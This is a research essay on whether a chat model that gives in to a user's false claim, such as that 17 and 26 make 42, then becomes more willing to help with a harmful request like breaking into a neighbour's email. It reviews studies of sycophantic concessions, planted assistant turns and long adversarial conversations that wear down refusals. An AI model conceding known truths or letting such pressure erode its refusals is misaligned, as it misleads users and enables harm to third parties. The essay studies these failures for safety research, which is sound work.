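# Does conceding an obvious falsehood make a language model more compliant afterward?

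## The question and the terms it needs

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer messages in ordinary language. They decline some requests because an answer could help someone do harm, and they sometimes agree with a user who insists on something false. AI safety researchers study both behaviors, but mostly separately. Nobody yet knows whether agreeing with a false claim makes a model more likely to then comply with a harmful request.

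In an invented exchange, a user asks for the sum of 17 and 26, and the model answers 43. The user says it is 42, and the model goes through the sum again. When the user repeats more firmly that it is 42, the model apologises and agrees. The user then asks for help getting into a neighbour's email account, which the model would have declined if that had been the only message. The question is whether the earlier exchange about the sum changes the model's response to this request.

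An *obvious falsehood* is a claim the model reliably rejects when no one presses it, such as that 17 and 26 make 42. *Pushback* is disputing a correct answer without offering new evidence, as the user does here. A *concession* (many papers write "capitulation") is endorsing the false claim despite giving the right answer to a neutral question. A *refusal* is declining a request, such as the one for the email, because of its possible harm. *Harmful compliance* is substantive help with a request that the model's developer wants it to refuse.

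Many replies fall in between. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a study of cybersecurity questions, uses a separate label, "bounded assistance", for replies that are useful but hold back the operational part. A model might explain how people recover their own lost passwords. The study also counts separately the cases where the provider blocks the request and the model writes nothing, since such a block reveals little about the model's own willingness to help.

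### What the model has in front of it

A chat model produces each reply from the whole transcript, including its own earlier replies, rather than remembering the sum as a person would. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request to a model as independent and stateless. To continue a conversation, the developer sends the previous output back as input, or has OpenAI's servers do it. Anthropic's *Working with messages* explains that the earlier assistant turns need not have come from the model. A researcher can therefore write a reply, called a *planted turn*, show it to the model as its own and see what comes next.

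So the apology over the sum is still in the transcript when the email request arrives, and text like that can affect later replies. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared conversations that kept the model's earlier replies with versions that left them out, across three models and 48 tasks. Among the model-task pairings where only one version succeeded, 34 succeeded without the replies and 5 with them. Mistral-7B, a small open model, tended to stay stuck needing more information when the transcript included its own replies, and answered when they were left out.

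Conversation history can also make a model less compliant. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), five models wrote all 130 workplace announcements and emails when there was no prior conversation. But after a conversation that ended in a decision not to rehire a former employee, Claude wrote the email reversing that decision in only 2 of 15 runs. So we can't predict whether a concession will make a model more or less compliant just from knowing that the model rereads it.

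Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to be helpful and to refuse some requests. One common method rewards the replies that people rate highly, and people tend to favour agreement, as Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. Refusals also come largely from this later training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, plays a central part in how it trains them. For some especially high-stakes behaviours, Anthropic sets "hard constraints", lines that Claude should never cross. A request involving a neighbour's email account presumably falls well short of those, so the model has to weigh competing considerations.

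### What counts as a concession

Concessions are a form of *sycophancy*, in which a model favours what the user wants to hear over its own best judgement. Sycophancy need not involve a false fact, as when a model flatters a bad poem. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use "factual sycophancy" for the narrower case in which a model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognise as false because the user appears to support it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the shift makes the reply less sound. Without the third condition, a model would count as sycophantic whenever it accepted a valid correction from the user.

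Suppose the user had written instead that the second number was a misprint and should have been 25. Then 42 would be right, and the model should change its answer. This change can look identical to the concession in the invented exchange if a reader only skims the transcript for apologies. *BASIL* (2025) points out that counting switched answers, the usual way of measuring sycophancy, can include rational switches, because the user's message may contain valid evidence. Shapira and colleagues judge a change of mind by the support available when the model makes it. Whether the new answer turns out to be correct doesn't affect that judgment, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true.

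*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) formalizes this as two requirements. *Pressure independence* holds if pressure doesn't change the probabilities of the model's possible answers when the question and evidence stay the same. *Evidence responsiveness* holds if those probabilities change when the evidence supports the opposite position, at any level of pressure. A model that ignored everything its users told it would meet the first requirement and fail the second.

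Backing down can even be an improvement. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) assigned models a side to argue against human participants. The models conceded in 8.0% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, and in 1 of the 1,467 where they defended the truth. A count of concessions would treat them all as failures, although nearly all of them moved the model toward the truth.

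Role-play also needs to be distinguished from conceding a falsehood. If the user asks for a story about a shopkeeper who thinks 17 and 26 make 42, the model can write the line without endorsing it. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, uses Anthropic's term "performative assertions" for statements made as a character or as devil's advocate. Researchers who try to prevent false statements can easily damage a model's ability to make these. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) tested an edit meant to stop models from lying on instruction, using 150 legitimate requests for a false statement in stories, role-play and counterfactuals. The edited models still rarely refused, but one of them, Llama, complied with only 54% of the role-play requests, down from 98%, because it kept correcting the claim instead.

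Uncertainty is the hardest of these to separate out. A model that never knew the answer and follows a confident user has not abandoned an answer of its own. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave open models the same multiple-choice question 100 times and computed the entropy of the answers, which is zero when the model always picks the same option and grows as its picks scatter. Then they suggested a new, wrong option and invited the model to stay or switch. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time when its entropy had been zero and 77.2% of the time when it had been above zero. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* reports a similar gap on difficult logic puzzles, where models adopted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not solve and 3.5% of those about puzzles they could.

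A model can answer a question consistently without knowing the answer, and Guo and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the model's first answer was right. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a stricter screen that comes close to a working test for an obvious falsehood. It keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the researchers swap the options around.

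Even then, some answers change for reasons unrelated to the user, because models are not perfectly stable. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) allows for this by inserting a verdict in the transcript and following it with either an opposing opinion or a neutral remark. Only the extra reversals after the opposing opinion, compared with the neutral remark, count as capitulation.

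### Carry-over, common cause and prediction

The *carry-over* claim is that a concession itself raises later compliance in the same conversation. In the example, this means that the model would have been less likely to help with the email account if it had held to 43 and everything else had stayed the same. It would be natural to conclude this if, across many conversations, harmful compliance were more common in those that also contained a concession.

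The same finding could have a *common cause*, something that produces both concessions and harmful compliance without one leading to the other. The model may give in easily in general, on arithmetic as well as on safety, or the user may be someone who keeps pushing until the model gives in.

*Prediction* is a weaker claim than carry-over or a common cause. It means only that a concession is a sign of trouble, whatever the reason. If so, anyone monitoring conversations has reason to look more closely at those that contain a concession.

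Prediction can hold when carry-over is entirely absent, and invented numbers show how. Let half of all users be persistent. Persistent users obtain a concession in 40% of their conversations and harmful compliance in 20%. For everyone else the figures are 5% and 2%. Within each group the two events are independent, so a persistent user who has just won a concession has the same 20% chance of harmful compliance as one who has not. In 2,000 conversations, split evenly, that gives:

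| Users | Conversations with a concession | Harmful compliance among them | Conversations without a concession | Harmful compliance among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |
| Others | 50 | 1 (2%) | 950 | 19 (2%) |
| All | 450 | 81 (18%) | 1,550 | 139 (9%) |

Harmful compliance is twice as common after a concession (18%) as without one (9%), but the concession causes none of the increase. It indicates that the user is probably persistent, since 89% of conversations with a concession involve a persistent user, compared with 39% of those without.

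The difference matters for what a developer should do. A developer who took the bottom row as proof of carry-over might train the model never to concede, expecting about 40 fewer cases of harmful compliance. All 220 cases would still occur, because users would be just as persistent, and the developer would have lost a useful warning sign. If carry-over were real, preventing the concession, or just deleting it from the transcript, should make the next reply safer. Both explanations could be true at once, and they would be very hard to distinguish in ordinary chat logs.

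Salmani and Lewis (2026) faced a version of this problem in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They had one copy of a model play a persistent user with a harmful goal while another copy answered, and ran the conversation to 101 turns. Across three open models and two harmful requests, an automated classifier judged 85–100% of first replies safe, but 15–44% of replies at the end. The assistant could have become less reliable, or the simulated user could have become better at getting harmful replies. To distinguish these explanations, they ran the classifier on the user's messages too, and found that those generally became safer while the assistant's replies became less safe. They take this as a hint that the conversation history itself contributes to the decline, but concede that a message can pass the classifier and still pursue the harmful goal indirectly.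 Even if the history does contribute, the design doesn't separate the effects of repeated requests, partial help and length, and it includes no plain falsehood.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A simple experiment could isolate carry-over. In every trial, the user disputes an obvious truth in the same words. The model's last reply about it is randomly assigned to either keep the right answer or concede. The user then makes an unrelated request that the model should refuse, and the experimenter counts how often the model complies.

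Planted turns would make the random assignment possible. If the experimenter instead waited to see whether the model conceded, the comparison would be confounded like the one in the table above, this time by how inclined the model already was to give in rather than by how persistent the user was. A *direct ask*, in which the final request is the whole conversation, would measure the model's compliance without any history.

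No one appears to have published a test of this question. The nearest design is in Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies a different manoeuvre, in which the user makes a large request, the model refuses, and the user then makes a smaller one. Jordan held the final request fixed, varied the turn before it and compared the results with asking directly. A test of concessions would need to allow for one of the control results. When the model had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, compliance fell on all nine models, by between 3.7 and 34.5 percentage points.

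A conversation in which the model concedes a falsehood should be compared with one in which it holds firm, because both include an earlier exchange. If it were compared only with a direct request, the general drop in compliance after an earlier exchange could hide a real carry-over effect. Jordan's final requests asked for an unflattering opinion about some class of institution, and the drop may well be a different size for requests that could do serious harm.

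There is a good deal of related evidence, but each kind has a gap. Persuasion experiments use the *foot-in-the-door* technique from psychology, in which a person who has granted a small request becomes more likely to grant a larger one. Researchers can vary the earlier step at random, but it is usually a favour or a milder version of the final request rather than agreement with a false claim.

In staged conversations, researchers plant earlier conduct and observe what the model does next. *History Anchors* (2026) does this with past actions, for 17 models. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, models complied with ambiguous cybersecurity requests 75.3% of the time when asked directly, 57.8% after planted refusals and 81.0% after planted acceptances. The planted acceptances were of the same request, so they are a much closer precedent than conceding a wrong sum. Many more staged histories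 come from research on *jailbreaks*, which are inputs or conversations built to get harmful compliance from a model trained to refuse, though jailbreaks usually change several things at once.

Other researchers look inside the model. *Steering* changes a model's internal activations while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Shapira and colleagues went further and set a small number of weights to zero. Such work can show whether conceding and complying use the same internal mechanisms. That would favour a common cause, but it would not show that using those mechanisms once primes them for the next request. *Fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, has much the same limit. So do projects such as *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), which make a model more or less sycophantic and then measure its refusals. These methods change the model's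 disposition permanently, whereas a concession only adds a few lines to one transcript.

Audits such as *The Granularity Gap* (2026), on Google's Gemini models, test whether sycophancy and failing to refuse go together, a correlation that a common cause would produce. Monitoring studies test prediction directly, often scoring a warning signal by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A signal can have a high AUROC, as concessions would in the table, without causing the behavior it predicts.

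## Why a concession might or might not carry over

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people since the 1960s. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported the first experimental test of the foot-in-the-door technique in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966).

### Small favours and large ones

In their first experiment, a caller asked Californian housewives to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to classify their household products. Of the women who heard only this request, 22.2% agreed, compared with 52.8% of those who had answered a few questions about household soaps three days earlier. In another group, the women had agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them, and 33.3% accepted the visit. With 36 women in each group, that is not reliably different from 22.2%, so agreeing to a small request may matter less than carrying it out.

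The second experiment varied the task and topic of a small first request. Two weeks later, a different person made the large request, which was to put up a big, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" in the front garden. Only 16.7% of people who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76.0% of those first asked to display a little sign about safe driving. When the small request was to sign a petition instead of displaying a sign, was about keeping California beautiful instead of safe driving, or differed in both ways, between 47% and 48% agreed, still far above 16.7%.

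Of these cases, asking people to sign a petition about scenery and then to display a road-safety sign is the most similar to getting a model to concede a false sum and then making a request about an email account. It suggests that compliance can carry over between unrelated topics, at least in people. But both requests were for good causes, and nobody had to do anything they thought wrong.

Later experiments found much smaller effects. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon's 1984 meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation between receiving the small request and granting the large one at 0.17, even under optimal conditions. The corresponding figure for the 1966 group with matching signs is about 0.59. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that about 58% agreed with the small request first and 42% without it. *The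 Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original procedure in two countries. The technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013.

The meta-analysis also found that the technique works only when the topic is prosocial, so it may be a poor guide to harmful compliance. The delay between the two requests made no overall difference. However, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied both the delay and who made the second request. People who had granted the small request were more likely to grant the large one than people who had heard only the large one, except when the same person made both requests without a delay. In that case they were less likely to grant it. Most chats with a language model resemble that case, since the same user makes every request without a pause.

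Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request start to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. This became known as the self-perception account, after the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory that people infer their attitudes partly from what they do. The theory implies that paying people for the first favour should weaken the effect, because the money then explains why they did it. Dillard and colleagues did find that an incentive for the first request made a difference. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found the usual effect among people with a clear idea of who they are, which also fits. But Dolinski (2009) reported a result that seriously challenges the account.

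According to the consistency account, people dislike acting out of line with what they have already done. In *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001) build on earlier evidence that the foot-in-the-door technique works better on people with a strong preference for consistency. They also describe a reverse effect, in which agreeing first makes people less willing later. It would be hard to explain both effects with a single mechanism. In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) argues that several processes operate together, including self-perception, consistency, commitment and reactance, which is resistance to feeling pushed. On this view, whether the technique works depends on which processes the situation brings out.

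### Saying what one does not believe

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) describes an experiment that came closer to having people endorse a falsehood than asking them for a favour does. Male students at Stanford spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, such as repeatedly giving 48 square pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, actually a student hired by the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards an interviewer asked everyone how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who had told no lie gave an average of −0.45, those who had lied for $20 gave −0.05, and those who had lied for $1 gave +1.35.

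Festinger and Carlsmith explain this by *cognitive dissonance*, the tension between two conflicting thoughts, here "the tasks were dull" and "I said they were fun". They suggest treating its size as a function of D / (D + C), where D stands for the thoughts that clash with the statement and C for those that justify making it. A payment of $20 adds a lot to C, so the fraction is small and the student can keep thinking the tasks were dull. A payment of $1 hardly justifies the lie, and the easiest way to reduce the tension is to decide that the tasks were quite interesting.

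Each group had only 20 students, after the experimenters discarded seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Two of the seven had told the woman that the tasks were really boring. Dropping people who won't go along can bias a comparison in the same way as looking only at models that happened to concede.

Even if we accept the result, it shows only that the students changed their minds about the tasks they had lied about, not that someone who has told one lie will more readily tell another or do something worse. The more useful lesson for language models is that, if anything like dissonance occurs in them, a concession after one mild objection should have a larger effect than one that took twenty angry messages.

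The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, a test for people who may be vulnerable in police interviews, includes a step very like pushback. The interviewer reads out a story and asks questions about it, many of them misleading. Regardless of the answers, the interviewer then tells the person that they made mistakes and asks all the questions again. "Yield 1" measures how far people accept the misleading content the first time, "Yield 2" how far they accept it after the criticism, and "Shift" how much they change their answers (Hein, Scheuble and colleagues, 2021, *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*).

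A separate questionnaire, the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale, measures how readily people go along with requests and instructions in general. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* (2024) names eagerness to please and avoidance of conflict as the main drivers of compliance. In *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to immediate and delayed suggestibility* (2026), compliance scores had their strongest correlation, a medium-sized one, with Yield 2. They did not correlate significantly with delayed suggestibility, which the study treats as a sign that the false information has entered someone's memory. Compliant people seem to give in to the interviewer without necessarily coming to believe what they say.

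People who yield to false suggestions under pressure tend to be more compliant in general, though the two tendencies are only partly related. Because the scales measure stable traits, this is a human example of a common cause behind both tendencies rather than of one concession making someone more compliant afterward.

### How carry-over could work in a model

Any carry-over in a language model has to come through the transcript. One possibility is that the model continues the pattern. Pretraining teaches it to continue documents in the way they usually go, so after the assistant has given in once, giving in again is a plausible continuation. Refusals seem to persist in a similar way. Jordan cites a study of jailbreak attempts whose success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that opened with a refusal. However, the study didn't assign refusals at random, so the opening requests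 in those conversations may simply have been more blatant.

In the invented exchange about the sum, the assistant gives the right answer, holds to it once, and gives in when the user insists. A model that continued this pattern faithfully would first decline to help with the email account, then help once the user repeated the request. An experimenter who stopped at the first reply would see a refusal and conclude that the concession had no effect.

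The model might also *infer a pliable character* from its own earlier replies, much as people do in the self-perception account. An assistant that apologises for a correct sum is more likely to be timid, and a timid assistant might also help with the email account. Suppose, for illustration, that one assistant in five is pliable, and that pliable assistants concede to a mild objection 50% of the time and firm ones 5% of the time. After a concession, the probability that the assistant is pliable rises from 20% to 71%. If the user instead argues for an hour, until 95% of pliable assistants and 60% of firm ones have conceded, a concession raises the probability only to 28%. The inference is weaker because the hour of argument, like the $20, gives a reason for the concession that has little to do with character. A model need not do this calculation explicitly for its replies to follow the same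 logic.

If a model has a general tendency to please, that tendency would cause both the concession and the later compliance, and the concession itself would not make the model more compliant. Some researchers have looked for this tendency in individual neurons linked to over-compliance.

The model might also *treat the user as an authority*. Suppose the user adds that the neighbour is abroad and has asked for help getting into the account. The model can't check this, so its answer depends partly on how far it trusts the user. Having just accepted the user's arithmetic over its own, it may take the user's word here too. This differs from trying to please the user. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* reports that, in people, going along with family and friends and going along with people in authority are separate components of the compliance scale. One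 problem with the authority explanation is that someone who insists that 17 and 26 make 42 has given the model a good reason not to trust them about anything else.

### Why there might be no effect, or the opposite one

Conceding a harmless falsehood reveals little about how a model will treat a harmful request. A shop assistant who humours a customer about the weather will still refuse to open the till. In the example with invented numbers, the pliable assistants may be pliable only about things that don't matter, in which case even a 71% probability of being pliable implies nothing about the email account. I think this would be hard to settle without an experiment, because it depends on which weaknesses models have learned from human text to group together.

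Refusal may also depend on a different judgement from the one the user got the model to change. The user got it to abandon a belief about a sum, whereas it decides whether to refuse based on whether a request could hurt someone. Jordan cites evidence from Zhao and colleagues (2025) that models encode their assessment of harm separately even from the refusal itself. A concession could therefore leave the model's assessment of the email request unchanged. But because the assessment and the refusal are separate, the model could also become less ready to refuse the request while still registering it as harmful.

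Finally, the pressure might arouse suspicion. A user who spends several messages disputing simple addition looks like someone testing the model, so a later request for help getting into a neighbour's account looks worse than it would alone. This would resemble reactance in people. The suspicion would lower compliance compared with a direct request, but it could cancel out in a comparison between models that conceded and models that didn't, because it would come from the user's pushback, which both received.

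### Telling the accounts apart

These accounts make different predictions about when an effect should appear:

| Account | Does the later request need a related topic? | Must the model be the author of the concession? | Does a planted concession work? | Must the pressure continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the pattern | Not strictly, but it helps | No | Yes | Probably |
| Inferring a pliable character | No | Yes | Yes, if it passes as the model's own | No, and heavy pressure weakens the effect |
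| General tendency to please | No | The concession itself does nothing | No | No |
| User as an authority | The request must depend on the user's word | No | Yes | No |
| Suspicion of the user | No | No | Compliance falls anyway | No, but more pressure means a larger fall |

Comparing planted and spontaneous concessions is probably the most useful test, because a common cause of conceding and complying can't explain a rise in compliance after a planted concession. A null result with planted concessions is harder to interpret, since an apology the model would never have written might have no effect because it is out of character.

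An experimenter could test whether authorship matters by showing the same concession either as the model's own reply or as a passage the user copied from another chatbot. A difference in later compliance would favour the character account. Adding one turn, in which the user repeats the harmful request after a refusal, would test for continued pressure. Several of these processes could operate at once, as Burger argues they do in people, and their mixture could differ between models.

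### Cognitive dissonance in language models

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) tested a version of the authorship question on a language model, using opinions instead of refusals. The psychologists had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then told the model to set the essay aside and give its true view of Putin. Its ratings still shifted in the direction of the essay. With 50 essays of each kind, the average rating was about one standard deviation above the control after a favourable essay and about one below it after a critical one.

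Lehr and colleagues recognised that this could be a "context window effect", in which praise earlier in the text makes later praise more likely regardless of the model's role in producing it. Their second study, with 900 trials, therefore varied the instructions. In half the trials, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the rest, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them, as dissonance researchers do with people. The gap between the favourable and critical conditions was about 1.8 standard deviations when the model was ordered and 2.3 when it was offered an apparent choice. They had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays, and better writing did not explain the difference. They conclude that GPT-4o shows an analogue of human self-consistency.

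Much of the shift can be explained without dissonance. In Lehr and colleagues' results, roughly three quarters of the gap appeared even when the model was simply instructed to write the essay, a condition in which dissonance theory predicts little change, and they accept that context effects may account for part of it. Giving the model an apparent choice also made its ratings of Putin slightly more favourable whichever essay it had written, so the wording itself had some influence. The evidence from people is weaker than it was, because when David Vaidis and colleagues repeated the essay-writing experiment across 39 laboratories in 2024, giving participants a choice made no reliable difference to their attitudes.

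Cummins and colleagues replied in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025). They found that an essay's slant moved GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written the essay. They argued that the model was responding to the content of its prompt, which requires nothing like a self. If so, the result belongs in the first row of the table. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answered that they had never claimed the model was sentient, and offered new data which they say invalidate the evidence about authorship. The objection by Cummins and colleagues does not by itself explain why the shift was larger when the model appeared to have a choice, but a model trained on human writing could respond to language about choice in many ways besides dissonance.

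Either way, GPT-4o was rating the man it had just written about. A concession about a sum adds nothing about email accounts to the context, so there would be much less in the context that could produce this kind of effect.

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, simulated the classic experiments, including a version of the dull-task experiment, and got a different result. They used Gemma 2, an open model from Google, to play participants with their own personalities and memories. When the model had no further guidance, the participants' attitudes did not change in any condition. Their attitudes changed only when the researchers built a theory into the simulation. In the version based on Festinger's theory, for instance, the model had to look for conflicts among the participant's attitudes, beliefs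 and behaviour, propose three ways to resolve any serious one, and choose the most plausible.

Even these versions needed a lot of manual adjustment. At first every participant started the day in the same café, which clashed with some participants' personalities and caused dissonance before the experiment began. The simulations show that a model can act out dissonance when its instructions spell out the steps, but they aren't evidence that conceding a falsehood triggers the same process without those instructions.

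## How often models concede false claims, and whether the concession lasts

If models almost never concede an obvious falsehood, or if they go back to the right answer as soon as the user stops insisting, a concession has much less opportunity to affect later requests. Researchers have measured how often models concede and whether the concession lasts, but mostly with claims far less obvious than a wrong sum.

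### How often models give in

In the standard test, the researcher asks a neutral question, keeps it only if the model answers correctly, has a user push back, and then asks for the answer again. The concession rate is the share of those correct answers that the model gives up. A model that got 80 of 100 sums right and then gave up 8 of those 80 answers would have a rate of 10%. Few studies follow these steps exactly, and small departures can change what the rate measures.

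*PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni) compared 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice exam questions from 13 subjects. The researchers asked each question once alone and once with an added sentence in which a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician for the medical questions, confidently named a wrong option. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the expert's wrong answer 3.6% of the time, and its much older GPT-4 did so 80.3% of the time.

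Many of the answers counted as following the expert aren't concessions, because the model would have picked the same wrong option anyway. GPT-5 gave the expert's wrong answer 47 times, but in 35 of those cases it had already given that answer to the neutral question, and in another 5 it had given a different wrong answer. It switched from a correct answer to the expert's in the other 7 cases, or 0.6% of the questions it had got right. GPT-4 made that switch in 698 cases, or 74% of those it had got right.

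| Model | Gave the expert's wrong answer | Abandoned a right answer for it (share of right answers) | Gave the expert's wrong answer in elementary maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2% | 3% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 7% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 80.3% | 74% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 94.0% | 92% | 97% |

GPT-5 also corrected 14 of its own wrong answers when it saw the false claim, so its accuracy rose slightly. GPT-4's accuracy fell, and on average it was more confident in the wrong answers it adopted than it had been in its correct ones.

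The elementary maths questions come closest to obvious falsehoods, but there were only 100 of them, so a model that conceded 3% of the time could still have had no failures. *PARROT* has the expert state the false claim only once, which makes conceding less likely. It also presents the claim together with the question, which makes conceding easier because the model has no earlier answer to defend.

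In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026), six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated, and the user then challenged their answers. The models changed 4–11% of their answers when the user only asked whether they were sure, and 15–34% when the user said they were wrong and asserted the opposite. Between 13% and 27.5% of all answers went from right to wrong.

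The "scaffolding" in the title refers to the extra turns of conversation. The models had no tools and carried out no tasks. Fake hotel reviews are also very hard to spot. DeepSeek V3 got 51.5% right before any pressure, barely better than guessing, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 73.5%. Since the user contradicted every answer, the user was right whenever the model was wrong, and a model with little confidence in its answer would have had some reason to switch.

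Jittham's numbers are also inconsistent. On average, 19.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but the reported drop is 6.3 points. The 15–34% range is therefore only a rough estimate of how often older models changed uncertain judgements, and it is a poor basis for predicting how often they would accept a wrong sum.

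The best evidence on late-2026 models comes from longer conversations. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), another language model played a user who sent five messages and adapted to each reply. In the running example, a team lead insists without evidence that a colleague missed a deadline deliberately, and wants the assistant to take their side.

Across 390 such scenarios, the share in which a model was sycophantic ranged from 26.2% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra was near the low end at 27.4%. These rates include unearned praise and one-sided readings of the evidence. The failure closest to a concession was giving up a supported position because the user insisted. Models did this in 33% of conversations on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 46% by model.

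Pulipaka and colleagues chose scenarios partly for difficulty. They built two versions of each, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the tested models, failed only one version, they kept that version. The disputes concern everyday judgements, such as a colleague's motives, rather than plain facts. So the results show that current models often give in to a persistent user on such judgements, but they don't imply that the models would agree that 17 and 26 make 42.

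However, 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, so a test that stops after one message could miss most of them. GPT-5's 0.6% in *PARROT* may be a poor guide to how it responds when a user keeps insisting for five messages.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, made a cleaner comparison of eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by replaying the same conversation with and without one line of pushback. They counted only the extra answer changes that the pushback caused. The main questions were short moral stories in which the model had to judge the behavior wrong or acceptable. When the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than without the pushback, while Claude Opus 5 changed its answer no more often.

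### Why the rates vary so much

Guo and colleagues found that even a fairly recent model, GPT-5.4, is more likely to adopt a wrong suggestion when it is uncertain. Depending on the subject, it switched to the suggestion 5.5–16.6% of the time on questions where all its sampled answers had agreed, and 16.3–29.9% of the time where they had disagreed. The questions were difficult ones on medicine, economics and business, and the rates include cases in which the model's first answer was also wrong.

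Uncertainty makes a bigger difference in Huang and Zhang's moral stories. A confident opposing opinion raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer by 91.7 percentage points on the ten stories where it was most divided, compared with 25.5 points across all 240 stories. On stories where 21 separate samples had all agreed, the increase was 17.5 points. So uncertainty explains much of the yielding, but a model sometimes yields even when it answers consistently.

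Guo and colleagues also varied how plausible the suggestion was and who supposedly made it. Models generally switched more often when the suggested wrong option was one they had been prone to choose before, or when the suggestion was attributed to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. An obvious falsehood is implausible almost by definition, so rates measured with plausible exam options probably overstate how often models accept an obvious falsehood from an ordinary user.

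The wording of an objection matters at least as much as its timing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined SycEval, a benchmark that Aaron Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. Its objections range from a bare "I think you are wrong" to one backed by a made-up citation. In SycEval's results, models yielded more to objections made before they answered than to those made after. But the mildest early objections named a specific answer and the mildest late ones didn't, so wording may explain some of the difference.

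When Gupta and colleagues added a named answer to the late objections, models gave the user's answer 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. When both kinds of objection named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five comparisons. The researchers tested only small open models, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones, but the problem with the comparison doesn't depend on the model.

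The type of objection can change which model looks most sycophantic. Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite verdict with users who merely disputed the model's answer. The model rankings under the two kinds of pushback had an average correlation of about zero. GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points when the user stated an opinion but only 4.7 when the user mildly disputed its answer, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13.1 points for the opinion and 21.7 for the dispute.

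This affects any attempt to use concessions as a sign of something else. In the invented exchange, the user applies both kinds of pressure by disputing 43 and naming 42. A model that keeps its answer when asked "are you sure?" may still accept "it is 42", and a single score for how readily it concedes would not show this difference.

Where the formatting instruction appears can also affect how often a model yields. Gupta and colleagues moved a request to answer with a single letter from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, this raised the rate of yielding by 19.0 points for one small Qwen model and lowered it by 7.8 for another. The wording also changed slightly, but that alone would not easily explain the opposite effects.

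Open-ended replies add another source of error, because a second language model usually judges whether the first one conceded. Gupta and colleagues cite a complaint by Batzner and colleagues (2025) that researchers typically don't check such judges against human opinion. Gupta and colleagues checked their own judge on 48 replies and found that it agreed with the majority of four people about as well as the people agreed with one another. The kappa values, which measure agreement beyond chance and equal 1 when agreement is perfect, were 0.70 and 0.63 respectively.

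Pulipaka and colleagues found similar levels of agreement for their more complicated categories. Their judge's agreement with human labels was 0.63 on conversations held back for testing, and agreement between pairs of people was 0.60 on an earlier set. The judge is about as good as a person, but people often disagree about whether a model has been sycophantic. A sum is easier to judge, because the judge only has to check whether the model's answer is now 42.

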